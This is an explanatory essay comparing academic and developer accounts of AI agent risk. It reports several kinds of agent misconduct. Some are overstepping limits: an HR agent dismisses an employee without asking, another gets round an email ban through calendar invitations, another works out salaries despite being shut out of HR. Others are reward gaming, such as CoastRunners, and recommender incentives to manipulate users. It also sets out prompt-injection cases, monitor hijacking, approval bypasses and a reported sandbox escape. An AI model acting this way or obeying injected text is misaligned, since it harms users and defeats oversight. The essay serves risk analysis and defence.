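# Outside accounts of AI agent risk and what developer guidance left out

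## The two kinds of document and how to compare them

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal through several steps and actions with limited supervision. Since 2023 the companies that sell agents have published advice on building and using them safely. Over the same period, academics, civil-society groups and researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared AI models, have published their own accounts of what can go wrong. One criticism of the companies is that they paid too little attention to how responsibility is diluted when many parties share an agent, and to the possibility that people lose control of systems they have set running. Whether the criticism holds depends partly on what counts as too little, which is hard to judge because the two groups were mostly writing different sorts of document.

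### What an agent is, and who stands behind one

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that files expenses from a business trip. The agent reads each photo of a receipt, pulls out the amount and the vendor, picks an expense category and submits the claim through the employer's system. The system flags a hotel bill above the nightly cap. The agent has no record of the cap, so it stops and asks whether to fetch the expense policy from the shared drive before trying again. A chatbot would have explained how to file the claim, whereas the agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, repeating this loop until it finishes the task or needs a person.

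Beyond that core, definitions vary. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, found people applying the word "agent" to everything from programs that answer one prompt to customer-support systems that work through many steps. They define an agent as software that can make plans to fit its circumstances when it cannot be sure how each step will turn out. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, did not choose among the definitions and instead used four tests to select the 30 products in their survey. An agent had to work with little oversight, pursue a broad goal (in practice, make at least three tool calls on its own), change things in the world, and handle vague instructions across a range of tasks.

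Two papers from 2023 treat being an agent as a matter of degree. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, by Chan, Salganik and colleagues, calls the quality "agency", and *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, calls it "agenticness". In both, a system has more of it the better it pursues goals and acts on the world without detailed instructions. Chan and colleagues use "autonomy" more narrowly, for the capacity to run without human intervention. A factory robot, for example, has autonomy because it may work unattended for long stretches, but it has no agency because it affects only the product in front of it. Neither paper attributes consciousness to these systems, and Chan and colleagues insist that calling a system an agent takes no moral responsibility off the people who made it.

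Those people fall into three groups, named here as in the white paper. The model developer trains the underlying model, which broadly determines what the system can do. The system deployer builds and runs the larger system on top of the model, which includes writing the standing instructions, connecting the tools and providing the screen that people see. The user starts the agent and gives it a goal. In Shavit and colleagues' example of a scheduling assistant, OpenAI is the model developer because it trained GPT-4. An outside firm builds the app and writes its instructions and email template, while OpenAI runs the infrastructure that serves the model and connects it to tools, so the two companies share the deployer's role. The customer who wants a meeting arranged is the user. If the outside firm trains the model further on its own data, it also takes on part of the model developer's role.

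This division matters more now than it did when OpenAI proposed it. Nearly all of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. A few companies therefore supply the models for products that many others sell, and advice to "developers" may be meant for the companies that train models or for product developers, the teams that build agents on someone else's model.

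### Misuse, error and misalignment

Misuse is harm that happens because a person intends it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a hacker who uses an AI system to attack critical infrastructure. Error is harm that happens because the system fails at its task. In another example from the paper, an agent running a power grid has no information that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads the line and causes an outage.

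Misalignment is harm caused by a system pursuing something its users and makers did not intend. Chan and colleagues cite a small, well-known case in which researchers trained a system to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners, and it learned to leave the course and circle forever, scoring highly without completing the race. "Error" seems the wrong word because the system was very good at what its training rewarded, but the rewards did not capture what the programmers wanted.

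The line between misalignment and a mistake is not sharp. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "organize my files" and finds that it has restructured the system, adding new folders and removing supposed duplicates. Anthropic treats this as an alignment problem, but the user might just call it a mistake. Shah and colleagues might agree with the user, since they reserve "misalignment" for cases in which the system knowingly acts against the developer's intent (though they define "knowing" very broadly, to include biases absorbed in training). A comparison across the documents needs the wider meaning of misalignment to include cases like the file agent.

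OpenAI's white paper uses three different categories: failures, abuses and vulnerabilities. A failure is an agent doing its task badly or harmfully, and an abuse is someone using an agent to do harm. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets an attacker take over someone else's agent. In the terms above, such an attack is still misuse, but by an outsider, and the agent's own user may be among the victims.

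In misuse, error and misalignment, the harm comes from a particular system. Shah and colleagues add a fourth area, "structural risks", for harm that arises among many people, organisations or AI systems and that no change to one person's behaviour or one system's design would have prevented. They leave these risks outside the scope of their paper because, they say, such risks often call for new norms or institutions and are much harder for an AI developer to address. Chan and colleagues put similar harms near the centre of their paper.

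### The documents in order

Five documents carry most of the comparison.

- **February 2023.** Chan and colleagues, most of them at universities, urge researchers to anticipate the harms of increasingly agentic systems before such systems are common.
- **December 2023.** OpenAI's white paper proposes seven practices for keeping agents safe and their makers and users accountable.
- **February 2025.** Four Hugging Face researchers, Mitchell and colleagues, argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, meaning systems able to write and execute their own code beyond predefined constraints.
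- **August 2025.** Anthropic publishes its framework, with five principles for the agents it builds.
- **April 2026.** Anthropic follows up with *Trustworthy agents in practice*, which shows how those principles shape particular product decisions.

The order of publication makes it less likely that any gap arose because the companies had not heard the outside criticism. Shavit and colleagues cite Chan and colleagues as a source for the phrase "agentic AI systems". Chan and colleagues, in turn, cite earlier work by Shavit on tracking the computing power used in AI training, and both papers thank the philosopher Seth Lazar for his comments. In 2023, at least, "inside" and "outside" researchers were part of the same conversation. The distinction is also imperfect because Hugging Face is itself an AI company.

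The documents' dates also affect how much a missing warning means. In early 2023, Chan and colleagues were largely forecasting. One of their examples was a system, still in development, that could reportedly find and buy an item online from a single text command. Of the 30 products in the 2025 index, 24 came out or gained major agentic features in 2024 or 2025. A company that left out a risk in 2023 may have thought it remote. That explanation is less plausible for 2026, when Anthropic was describing products that people were already using.

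### Why the documents are not like for like

Builders read guidance to find out what to do, while legislators, regulators and worried citizens read risk taxonomies, which are ordered lists of the kinds of harm a technology may cause, to find out what to expect. This difference in purpose affects what each document includes. Shavit and colleagues ask which practices could prevent failures, vulnerabilities and abuses, and at what point in an agent's life each practice belongs. Somebody has to carry out each practice, so a harm that no single party could prevent fits badly into their paper. Chan and colleagues aim to anticipate harms, so they can list ones that nobody yet knows how to stop, and they even include a heading for harms "yet to be identified". Mitchell and colleagues argue for a position using a list of values, which they describe as a starting point for ethical deliberation.

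Researchers have tended to catalogue risks and mitigations separately. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) extracted 831 mitigations from existing documents and sorted nearly all of them into a new scheme of four categories and 23 subcategories. *The AI risk repository* (2024) had already classified risks by cause and by domain, and it raises the concern that AI developers may publish mitigation plans that lack detail or cover relatively few risks. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) combined corporate policies with rules from the EU, the US and China into a single scheme of 314 risk types, because categories that each sector draws up alone can leave gaps. That work mostly compared lists with other lists, whereas the comparison for agents is between a list and a set of instructions.

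Counting how often each document mentions a risk would be misleading, because Anthropic's framework is a short web post and the paper by Chan and colleagues runs to 26 pages with its references. The type of document also doesn't always match the type of author. OpenAI's white paper is mostly guidance but ends with several pages on the indirect effects of widespread adoption, and Chan and colleagues end with proposals for regulation.

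The choice of framing can still do harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’* reports that Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, objected to commentary that attributed the recklessness to the agent. She argued that saying the model "wants" or "chooses" makes the remedy look like more technical research on alignment, whereas saying the company designed, deployed and failed to contain it makes the remedies look like mandatory testing, incident reporting and liability. Her point was about how people describe an accident, but it also applies to documents written before one, because the way they describe a danger favours some remedies and some people to apply them.

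### A yardstick for "underplayed"

A simple tally is not enough, so it helps to look at how far each document goes in addressing each risk. The table shows the five possible answers for an accident that neither camp would dispute, in which an agent sends an email, such as a letter about someone's salary, to the wrong person.

| How far the authors took the risk | What a reader finds | The email to the wrong person |
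|---|---|---|
| Absent | Nothing | No word about messages going astray |
| Named | A mention | "Agents may contact the wrong people" |
| Analysed | An account of how the harm comes about and whom it hurts | Two contacts share a first name, the agent picks one, and nobody can call the letter back |
| Matched with a practice | Something people can do about it | The agent shows the full address and waits for approval |
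| Assigned | A party who must do it | The deployer must build the approval screen and the user must read it |

The steps in the table roughly follow ordinary risk management. *Risk management* (2018), the general standard from the International Organization for Standardization, covers identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating a risk, in that order. The table has no row for evaluation, in which an organisation decides how much a risk matters to it, because readers mostly can't see that step. The AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute, supports the table's last step. It recommends that organisations document roles and responsibilities for managing AI risks and make them clear to the people involved.

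The developers deal with the misdirected email quite well. Shavit and colleagues recommend a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action before the system takes it, for decisions too important to delegate. They also suggest a lighter measure, a ledger of the agent's actions, and add that actions people can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse. Nobody can unsend a letter about a salary, so by their reasoning it needs approval first. Anthropic lets users allow Claude to read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation. These measures take the risk to the fourth step, but the fifth is harder to reach. Shavit and colleagues leave open how the deployer should give users enough context to judge what they are approving. Elsewhere they write that "either the system deployer or the user" should check whether an agent suits a task, so each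 party can assume the other has done it.

On this measure, a developer's document underplays a risk if it leaves that risk on a lower step than other risks of similar weight that the developer was equally well placed to deal with. Without the comparison of weight, any short document would count as underplaying risks. Without the condition about being placed to deal with the risk, the measure would favour guidance and penalise documents that are candid about their scope. Chan and colleagues stop at analysis for many of their harms, and it would be odd to accuse them of underplaying anything. OpenAI's paper analyses the indirect effects of agents and leaves much of the remedy to society at large, and the hard part is deciding whether OpenAI could have done more by itself.

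The yardstick also measures what developers write, and a developer can write well about a risk while doing little about it. An approval screen counts as a practice even if tired users click through it, which OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge can happen. Outsiders often can't see what companies do with their products. Staufer and colleagues looked for public safety information on the 30 agents they studied and found none for 135 of the 240 entries. Developers had published agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of the agents.

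## How developers frame the risk: good practice by identifiable parties

Developers mostly write about agent risk as a question of who should do what, and the best argument for this is that people can act on the answer. An engineer who reads that an agent should get a person's approval before making a large payment can build the approval screen, but a warning that agents may cause financial loss gives the engineer little guidance on how to build an agent.

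Shavit and colleagues, who set out this approach most fully in their white paper for OpenAI, also had courts and insurers in mind. They wanted society to agree on the practices that a prudent model developer, deployer and user would follow, so that after an accident people could see who had fallen short. A judge could use this baseline to decide how much care to expect of each party. Companies could refer to it in their terms of use or insurance contracts, and an insurer might, for instance, charge more to cover an agent that can spend money without approval. Shavit and colleagues present the baseline as a possible foundation for a legal standard of care, not as the standard itself. They also think that many or all of their practices would hold up under other definitions of an agent, so the approach doesn't require agreement on one.

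### Agents with goals that people set

Shavit and colleagues measure agenticness by four components. Goal complexity is how hard the system's goal would be for a person and how wide a range of goals the system can reach. A program that answers questions about both law and programming has more of it than one that only sorts the questions by subject. Environmental complexity is how complex a setting the system can work in. A system that plays every board game expertly ranks above one that plays only chess, and one that can do work involving several organisations, many tools or a long stretch of time ranks higher still. Adaptability is how well the system copes with surprises. In customer service, human staff can deal with a request nobody foresaw, but an automated system that follows fixed rules usually can't. Independent execution is how far the system gets without a person stepping in, as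 with a car that drives itself under certain conditions.

Of the four qualities, only independent execution is about supervision. Customers would pay for the other three, which helps explain why developers don't see a rise in agency as bad in itself. The white paper compares two tools for a radiologist. One classifies images and makes the radiologist slightly more efficient. The other also compiles reports and asks patients basic follow-up questions, which could let the radiologist see many more patients. It stops short of claiming that such benefits clearly outweigh the risks.

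Shavit and colleagues also generally assume that people define an agent's goals and determine the environment it works in, and they set aside fully autonomous systems that choose their own goals. Their division of harm into failures, vulnerabilities and abuses follows naturally from this assumption. If a person sets the goal, an investigator can look to the people who built or chose the agent, to an attacker, or to the person who set a harmful goal. The same idea appears in OpenAI's sales material, where *A business leader's guide to working with agents* describes an agent as acting independently "while operating within guardrails set by humans". Shavit and colleagues seem to know this is a simplification, because elsewhere they allow that an agent might work around a restriction or interfere with an attempt to shut it down.

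### The seven practices

More than one party can usually prevent the same accident. In one of the white paper's examples, a user asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. A more reliable model might not have made the mistake, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, and the user could have declined to let the agent spend money. Shavit and colleagues intend their seven practices to overlap, so that if one fails to prevent an accident, another still can.

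Before anyone relies on an agent, the deployer or the user should evaluate whether it can do the task reliably. Testing this is difficult because agents work in long chains of actions. If an agent got each step right 99 times out of 100, and its errors were independent, it would complete a fifty-step task without error only about 60% of the time. One early deployer, building a GPT-4 agent to troubleshoot Amazon's cloud services, tested its information gathering, calculation and reasoning separately. Such tests help, but an agent can pass each one and still fail to combine the skills, and real use includes odd situations that no tester thought of.

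Limits and approvals guard against expensive or irreversible mistakes. Any of the three parties can restrict what an agent may do, and the deployer has to give users enough information to approve the rest sensibly. The authors would rule out some actions altogether, perhaps including control of weapons, and they suggest that deployers make agents pause periodically until a person has reviewed and reauthorised them. But a capable agent might get around a fixed rule. For example, an agent that is allowed to send email could persuade someone else to do what it may not do itself. Deployers can reduce the danger by running the agent in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), although the authors doubted that existing sandboxes would hold a highly capable agent. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which began with models escaping an isolated test environment, suggests they were right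 to doubt it.

Model developers can also shape an agent's default behaviour so that it fills gaps in its instructions sensibly. People who ask for help with a cake don't expect to have to say that they would rather not waste money. The agent should assume this, choose the least disruptive way of doing the job, and ask when it isn't sure what the user wants. But an agent that asks too often becomes tiresome, and if its questions touch on private matters, it collects sensitive information.

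Deployers are mostly responsible for making an agent legible, so that users can see its actions and reasoning. A user who can see these may notice that the agent is pursuing the wrong goal, or that an outsider's agent is trying to manipulate it. Language models can write out their reasoning in ordinary words, but early research had already found that they sometimes don't rely on what they write, so a user who trusts it may feel safer than they are. Asking the agent to justify itself afterwards doesn't solve the problem, because it is likely to make something up.

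Few users will read thousands of words of logs for every action, so the deployer or the user can set a second AI system to monitor the agent. Automatic monitoring can catch misbehaviour faster and more cheaply than any human reviewer could. But a hidden instruction that takes over the agent may also take over the monitor when the monitor reads it, and then nobody learns of the attack. Using the same model in both roles could also double the running cost, which would give deployers who compete on price a reason to cut back on monitoring.

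Attributability means being able to trace an agent's actions to a person. If the user or deployer won't prevent harm, as when a criminal runs an agent to scam strangers, attributability makes the criminal easier to catch. Each agent could carry a unique identifier, like a business's registration number, and a bank could demand to see it before allowing a transaction. Criminals would have a strong reason to forge identifiers. The white paper doesn't say who should issue them, but asks whether society could adapt existing systems, such as the certificate authorities that vouch for websites.

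Finally, the deployer should make sure that the user can interrupt the agent at any time, either entirely or for one kind of action, such as spending, in case other measures fail. Stopping an agent halfway through a job can cause its own problems. If it has sent two of five meeting invitations, two people expect a meeting that may not happen, so the authors suggest that the agent prepare a message in advance to tell them.

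The seven practices come with 35 bullet points of open questions, including what counts as sufficient testing and how to prevent rubber-stamp approvals. On the web page for the white paper by Shavit and colleagues, OpenAI offered grants of $10,000 to $100,000 for research into the effects of agents and ways to make them safe. It has since closed the programme.

### What OpenAI left out

Shavit and colleagues say their practices are not enough to fully address the risks of the AI systems of 2023, let alone catastrophic risks from more advanced ones. They offer nothing on protecting agents from hijacking, although they list vulnerabilities as one of three kinds of harm and expected hijacking to be a significant problem. They also avoid recommending ways to train a model, because methods were changing quickly and they considered the science of predicting a model's behaviour from its training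 to be in its infancy. A model developer therefore couldn't guarantee to deployers and users how its model would behave.

With training left out, the model developer clearly takes the lead in only one of the seven practices, default behaviours, despite its influence over the agent. Most of the others fall to deployers and users. OpenAI develops models, so a sceptic could see some self-interest here. The reason given in OpenAI's paper still seems a good one, because a baseline has to consist of things a prudent company knows how to do, and in 2023 nobody knew how to train a model that would reliably do what its user meant. The paper also raises the possibility that model developers should test whether their systems could help with cyberattacks or personalised propaganda. It accepts that effects no single agent causes, such as job losses or many systems failing together, will need more than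 the seven practices.

### Anthropic's principles and layers

Anthropic's guidance concerns its own products, so it covers design more than the division of duties among companies. Its 2025 framework has five principles: keep humans in control, make the agent's behaviour transparent, align it with human values and expectations, protect privacy, and secure the agent's interactions with other systems. Several of these resemble OpenAI's practices. For example, an agent that finds a company is overspending on software should get a person's agreement before it cancels any subscriptions. Anthropic also explains why transparency matters even when the agent is behaving well. An agent asked to reduce the number of departing customers might start writing to the facilities team about office layouts, which would baffle its user unless the agent explained that customers whose sales reps sit in a noisy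 open office leave more often. The user could then check whether the figures were right.

The privacy principle covers a danger that none of the seven practices addresses. An agent with memory may learn of a confidential decision while helping one department and mention it to another. On alignment, Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to measure reliably whether an agent's values match those of the people it serves, and says it will rely more heavily on transparency and control until it can.

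In its follow-up, *Trustworthy agents in practice*, Anthropic names two risks of greater autonomy. An agent may misread what its user wants and act on the mistake, or it may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in material it reads, which is called prompt injection. Anthropic expects both risks to grow as agents become more capable and businesses trust them with more. It divides an agent into four layers, and a fault in any one can undo good work in the others. The table applies these layers to the agent that files expenses.

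| Layer | What it is | In the expenses example | A possible fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained system that reasons and plans | Reads the receipt and decides whether to ask about the hotel bill | Obeys an instruction hidden in a document |
| Harness | The instructions and guardrails around the model | Says to flag anything over $100 | Lets the agent submit claims without confirmation |
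| Tools | The services the model can use | The company's expense system | Allows payments to anyone |
| Environment | Where the agent runs and what it can reach there | A work laptop inside the company network | Exposes files that have nothing to do with expenses |

The layers involve customers as well as builders, since Anthropic tells its customers to think carefully about the tools, permissions and environments they give an agent. In a letter to NIST a month earlier, Anthropic (2026) argued that the harness and the environment affect the severity of a failure more than the model does. A model that obeys a hidden instruction inside a tight sandbox may do little damage, but the same model with access to stored passwords could do a great deal.

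Anthropic has also changed how it asks for approval, to keep tired users from clicking through dozens of prompts. Claude Code, its programming agent, has a "Plan Mode" that presents the whole plan for the user to edit and approve before any work begins. Anthropic says this is the point where most users want to make the decision, but the approach depends on the plan being short enough to read.

Anthropic's usage data provides some evidence on oversight. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification on 16.4% of its turns, more than twice the rate on the simplest tasks. Experienced users of Claude Code let it act without individual approval about twice as often as new users did, but they also interrupted it more. Anthropic interprets this to mean that oversight "has not decreased, it has moved". That may be right, but users can interrupt only when they notice something wrong, and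 counts of interruptions don't show how much they missed. Anthropic also warns that no single company's users are representative.

### Attackers move to the centre

Much of the later guidance is about hijacking, which OpenAI set aside in 2023. Anthropic's example of a prompt injection is an email telling the agent to forward the last ten messages in the inbox to a stranger. A vulnerable agent might do it, because current models can't reliably tell the text they should work on from the instructions they should follow.

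*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) identifies two main risks, which are "rogue actions", meaning harmful or unintended things that an agent does, and the disclosure of sensitive data. An attacker might trick an agent into putting private data into a web address and then visiting it, which delivers the data to whoever runs the site. The paper proposes that every agent should have clearly defined human controllers, limited powers and observable actions. OpenAI had recommended something similar, but Díaz and colleagues would also change an agent's permissions to suit the task, so that an agent helping with creative writing temporarily can't delete files. They want to combine fixed software rules with the model's own judgement because the rules can't take enough account of context and an attacker can fool the model.

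Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find their weaknesses, produced a longer list. According to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), the team catalogued failures found in those tests, had colleagues across the company refine the list, and interviewed outside developers. The resulting *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, lists 27 failure modes. Sixteen concern security, meaning a loss of the system's confidentiality, availability or integrity. The other eleven concern safety, here meaning harm to users or society from the way the system behaves, such as giving some groups worse service.

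Bryan and colleagues consider prompt injection through outside material potentially the most significant failure, partly because it can lead to so many others. In one of their scenarios, an attacker plants an instruction in an agent's memory to copy every email to the attacker. The agent recalls the instruction each time it sends a message, so a single successful attack keeps working. They suggest controls that include giving each agent its own identifier and limiting which parts of the system can write to memory. The identifier lets the company that runs the agent assign permissions and keep an audit trail, whereas the one in OpenAI's paper was meant to let outsiders find out who was behind an agent.

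The second version, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (June 2026), added seven categories, all concerned with attacks or with information that would help an attacker. Three of them involve what the agent connects to. An attacker can tamper with the plugins, templates and tool descriptions an agent relies on, which can carry hidden instructions because they are often written in ordinary language. Attackers can also exploit the protocols that link agents to tools, for example by using a malicious server to override a trusted one's behaviour. When several agents work together, a compromised one can claim permissions it doesn't have, and the agent in charge may accept the claim.

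The remaining four concern a single agent. An attacker can redirect its goal with instructions that look like part of the job, or bias its later reasoning by planting information early in a long session. Text too small for a person to read can mislead agents that operate a computer through the screen. An agent may also reveal how it works, such as which tools it has and what triggers a request for approval, which helps an attacker decide what to target. Microsoft reports that, over a year of testing, its red team bypassed human approval more consistently than any other safeguard.

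Security suits the developers' way of framing risk because the attacker is an identifiable person and companies already have staff who restrict access and keep logs. Thinking in terms of practices also makes sense for security, because Microsoft can tell a team running an agent what to do in the next three months, beginning with an inventory of every plugin and tool description the agent uses.

### Harm when nothing malfunctions

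Agents can also do damage without any attacker. One example is a misdirected email, which in Díaz and colleagues' version goes to the wrong Mike. Bryan and colleagues describe a manager who asks an agent for advice about an underperforming employee. The agent, which has access to every function of the HR system, decides that dismissal is the best solution and dismisses the employee without asking. Another agent, told to keep adding entries to a database, runs low on space and deletes all the old entries to make room.

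Anthropic took this framing furthest in its letter to NIST, arguing that the institute's guidance has no category for such cases because it assumes that harm comes either from an outside attacker or from deliberate misuse. In one of the letter's examples, a user asks an agent to delete "all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person", meaning the messages that fit both descriptions, and the agent deletes those that fit either. Another agent, which has no access to email, finds that it can send a message by editing a calendar invitation. A third, barred from the HR system, works out people's salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage. Anthropic adds that a 2024 NIST draft on generative AI listed misalignment as a risk, but the final version dropped it.

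The salary example is a problem for anyone who hopes to manage agents through good practice. Somebody had already limited the agent's access by shutting it out of the HR system. An approval screen wouldn't have helped much, since opening a budget document looks harmless, and the log would have shown the agent reading files it was allowed to read. The company could restrict the shared storage too, but the agent probably needs it to be useful. Anthropic's other measures, such as training Claude to check when it is unsure, might catch some of these cases. For the rest, the letter asks NIST to develop terms precise enough for people to compare such failures across systems, rather than proposing a practice and someone to carry it out. It concedes that whether something counts as a failure often depends on what the user intended and what happened next.

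### What narrowed

While security guidance expanded, OpenAI's advice to people building products covered less than its white paper had. *A practical guide to building agents*, a 2025 handbook for product and engineering teams, presents guardrails as a way to manage data privacy risks, such as an agent leaking its own instructions, and reputational risks, such as an agent saying things that don't fit the brand. It describes seven kinds, including filters for personal information, checks that a question is on topic, and a rating of low, medium or high risk for each tool. It advises teams to begin with privacy and content safety, then add guardrails as they run into new failures. It keeps some of the white paper's advice, telling teams to check first whether a simpler program would do, and to bring in a person when the agent keeps failing or is about to do something risky, such as authorising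 a large refund.

The white paper by Shavit and colleagues asked whether some actions, such as entering a contract, should always need the user's approval, while OpenAI's handbook recommends human oversight of high-risk actions "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". The handbook also doesn't cover identifying an agent to the outsiders it deals with, and its guidance on stopping an agent mostly describes the agent handing control back when it gets stuck. A manual for a team's first agent can be expected to cover less, and OpenAI didn't withdraw the white paper. But a product team is more likely to use the manual, and could finish it without learning that OpenAI had once worried about harm to strangers.

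Microsoft's first version covered a wider range of risks. Bryan and colleagues include "organizational knowledge loss", with the example of a company that hands its financial records to an agent, then loses access when the supplier goes out of business, and no longer has staff who know how to do the accounts. They also include insufficient accountability, where employees sue over their bonuses and the company can't explain how the agent set them. None of the seven categories that Microsoft added in 2026 is of this kind. That is unsurprising, since they came from a red team's attacks on working systems, which would not reveal a company losing its expertise over several years.

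Developers have also become less clear about whether they want an agreed baseline. OpenAI had hoped that its practices would inform regulation and the courts. In its letter, Anthropic wants the government to focus on measurement, evaluation and information sharing, and argues that mandated designs could lock in the wrong approach and help less careful competitors. That is a reasonable worry while designs are still changing. Anthropic is less convincing on what would replace rules. It says that market incentives "are broadly aligned with improved security outcomes" because large customers demand security, but later says that incentives in the market for agent tools currently reward "shipping fast and connecting broadly".

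The companies also give conflicting advice. Google Cloud tells customers to break a task into smaller ones for several agents if it becomes too complex for a person to oversee. OpenAI's handbook recommends getting as much as possible out of a single agent first, because more agents add complexity. Anthropic notes that using separate agents can contain the damage from an attack, but also that an agent tends to trust messages from other agents more than outside data. An insurer trying to decide which arrangement a prudent company would choose could find support for using one agent or several.

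## Chan and colleagues, 2023: harms that grow with a system's agency

Chan and colleagues published ten months before OpenAI's white paper, which cites them, so their account anticipates the developers' framing rather than replying to it. They were arguing with other academics, and presented their paper in June 2023 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Researchers in that field had spent years documenting the harm that automated decisions do in areas such as policing and health care, mostly by studying systems already in use. Chan and colleagues wanted them to work out in advance what might go wrong as systems acted with less and less direction.

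### Four characteristics

Chan and colleagues' paper lists four characteristics of agency rather than strictly defining an agent. A system has more agency the more of these it has, especially in combination. The paper's example is a literature review. A researcher with a search engine types queries, opens papers, follows up bibliographies, takes notes and edits the text. A more agentic system would take the topic and do the rest, as WebGPT, an experimental OpenAI model that could browse the web, already did to some extent. Applying the characteristics to this example one at a time, which the paper doesn't do, makes the definitions easier to grasp.

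| Characteristic | The degree to which the system... | With a search engine | With the more agentic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it | The researcher decides which papers matter | The researcher supplies only a topic |
| Directness of impact | affects the world with no person in between | Nothing enters the review unless the researcher puts it there | The system writes the review itself |
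| Goal-directedness | acts as if its designers built it to achieve a particular measurable objective | The engine ranks pages for each query | The system works towards a finished review, perhaps one that raters would score highly |
| Long-term planning | makes decisions that depend on one another or look far ahead | Each search stands more or less alone | One paper's bibliography determines what the system reads next |

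The researcher no longer needs to say which papers are relevant and, Chan and colleagues add, no longer can. If the system overlooks a whole school of thought, a researcher who never saw the search results may not notice. OpenAI's four components, which came later, mostly describe how much a system can handle. Underspecification also describes how much the person left open, so it draws attention to the gap between what they asked for and what the system did.

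The characteristics also help to explain why Chan and colleagues call the factory robot autonomous but not agentic. Running unattended is closest to directness of impact, but programmers usually set the robot's movements in advance, which leaves little underspecified. If agency comes in degrees, the robot should have a little, so Chan and colleagues oversimplify when they say it has none. The distinction is still useful, because how long a machine runs alone is a poor guide to how much it might surprise people.

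### Agency without a change in who is responsible

Chan and colleagues wanted to correct the view that developers fully control what their systems do. They quote a 2017 paper by Johnson and Verdicchio, who placed whatever computer systems do "in the control of the humans that design them", and a 2020 review by Wieringa, who described algorithms as "basically instructions fed to a computer". That is accurate for many programs, but in machine learning, engineers write a learning procedure and the system's behaviour comes from training. Other scholars had acknowledged that bugs can take a system out of its makers' control. Chan and colleagues use agency to mean something other than bugs, since a system can work just as its training shaped it and still do things that nobody foresaw.

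Some critics had objected that talk of AI agency excuses companies, calling it a myth that hides the people behind a system, including the badly paid workers who prepare its data. Virginia Dignum made a similar complaint in 2026 about the break-in at Hugging Face. Chan and colleagues agree with nearly all of the critics' argument but draw the opposite conclusion. They say that insisting a system cannot have agency will keep people from recognising when they are giving up their own to it.

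Chan and colleagues answer the objection by comparing an AI system with an employee. In economists' terms, the employer is a principal, who delegates a task, and the employee is an agent, who carries it out with different information and incentives. Employees have agency, but a court can still hold an employer liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. Similarly, a company can be held responsible for a system that acts in ways the company did not choose. Chan and colleagues also cite a survey about fictional robots, in which respondents mostly held the developers, not the robots, morally responsible.

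The analogy answers the objection, because it shows that recognising agency in one party needn't reduce the responsibility of another. It is less useful for deciding who should pay. Negligent hiring is about an employer's carelessness in choosing someone, so by the same reasoning a company that had tested its agent thoroughly might escape liability. An employee also usually has one employer, while an agent may have a model developer, a deployer and a user. Philosophers were already writing about "responsibility gaps" between engineers and the results of their work. Chan and colleagues don't settle who should pay, but they say that holding individuals to account is not enough, because commercial pressure and company culture also shape what a developer does.

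### Small decisions that add up

Chan and colleagues call a harm systemic if it is embedded throughout a society and delayed if its cause takes time to have an effect. Such harms can come from decisions that hardly matter individually, which makes the harms easy to miss and hard to undo.

Chan and colleagues used rent as an example, citing a 2022 investigation by ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, into RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents. They treated the investigation as evidence that a single algorithm might have contributed significantly to rising rents across the US. A few days into the first pandemic lockdowns, one Boston tenant learned that her rent was going up, although people were leaving the city. Building staff insisted that the market rate was 6.5% above what she paid, but a few weeks later she saw an empty flat in the same building advertised for less.

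Renters began suing RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators in late 2022, alleging that RealPage's software enabled landlords to collude. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that a federal court has approved the settlements. The settlements don't prove the allegations, because the settling defendants deny wrongdoing and the court has not decided who is right, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. A judge has also approved a separate agreement between RealPage and the US Justice Department. It requires RealPage to stop using confidential, non-public information to help landlords set rents, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.

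The case is good evidence that people can suspect a harm of this kind, find parties to sue and win changes, though it took about four years. It is weaker evidence that harm grows with agency, because a simple tool can do systemic damage if enough people adopt it. RealPage's software helped landlords set prices, and building staff then defended those prices to tenants, so the software still affected tenants through people. If it did raise rents, that was because many landlords used it and it drew on private information about their competitors.

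Recommender systems are a better fit. Some of them use reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error to maximise a reward. A system that only has to predict the next click does well by matching what a user already likes, but one that has to raise engagement over months could also do well by changing what the user likes, perhaps towards material that is easier to supply. Researchers had shown by 2023 that systems that optimise over long periods have this incentive, and YouTube, Meta and Spotify were already using reinforcement learning in their live products. This evidence established only an incentive to manipulate users, and Chan and colleagues describe measuring actual manipulation in real products as an unsolved problem. They acknowledge evidence on both sides about whether social media harms mental health or increases political polarisation, but argue for caution because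 of the scale, since Facebook alone had almost three billion users.

### Losing power to machines or to a few people

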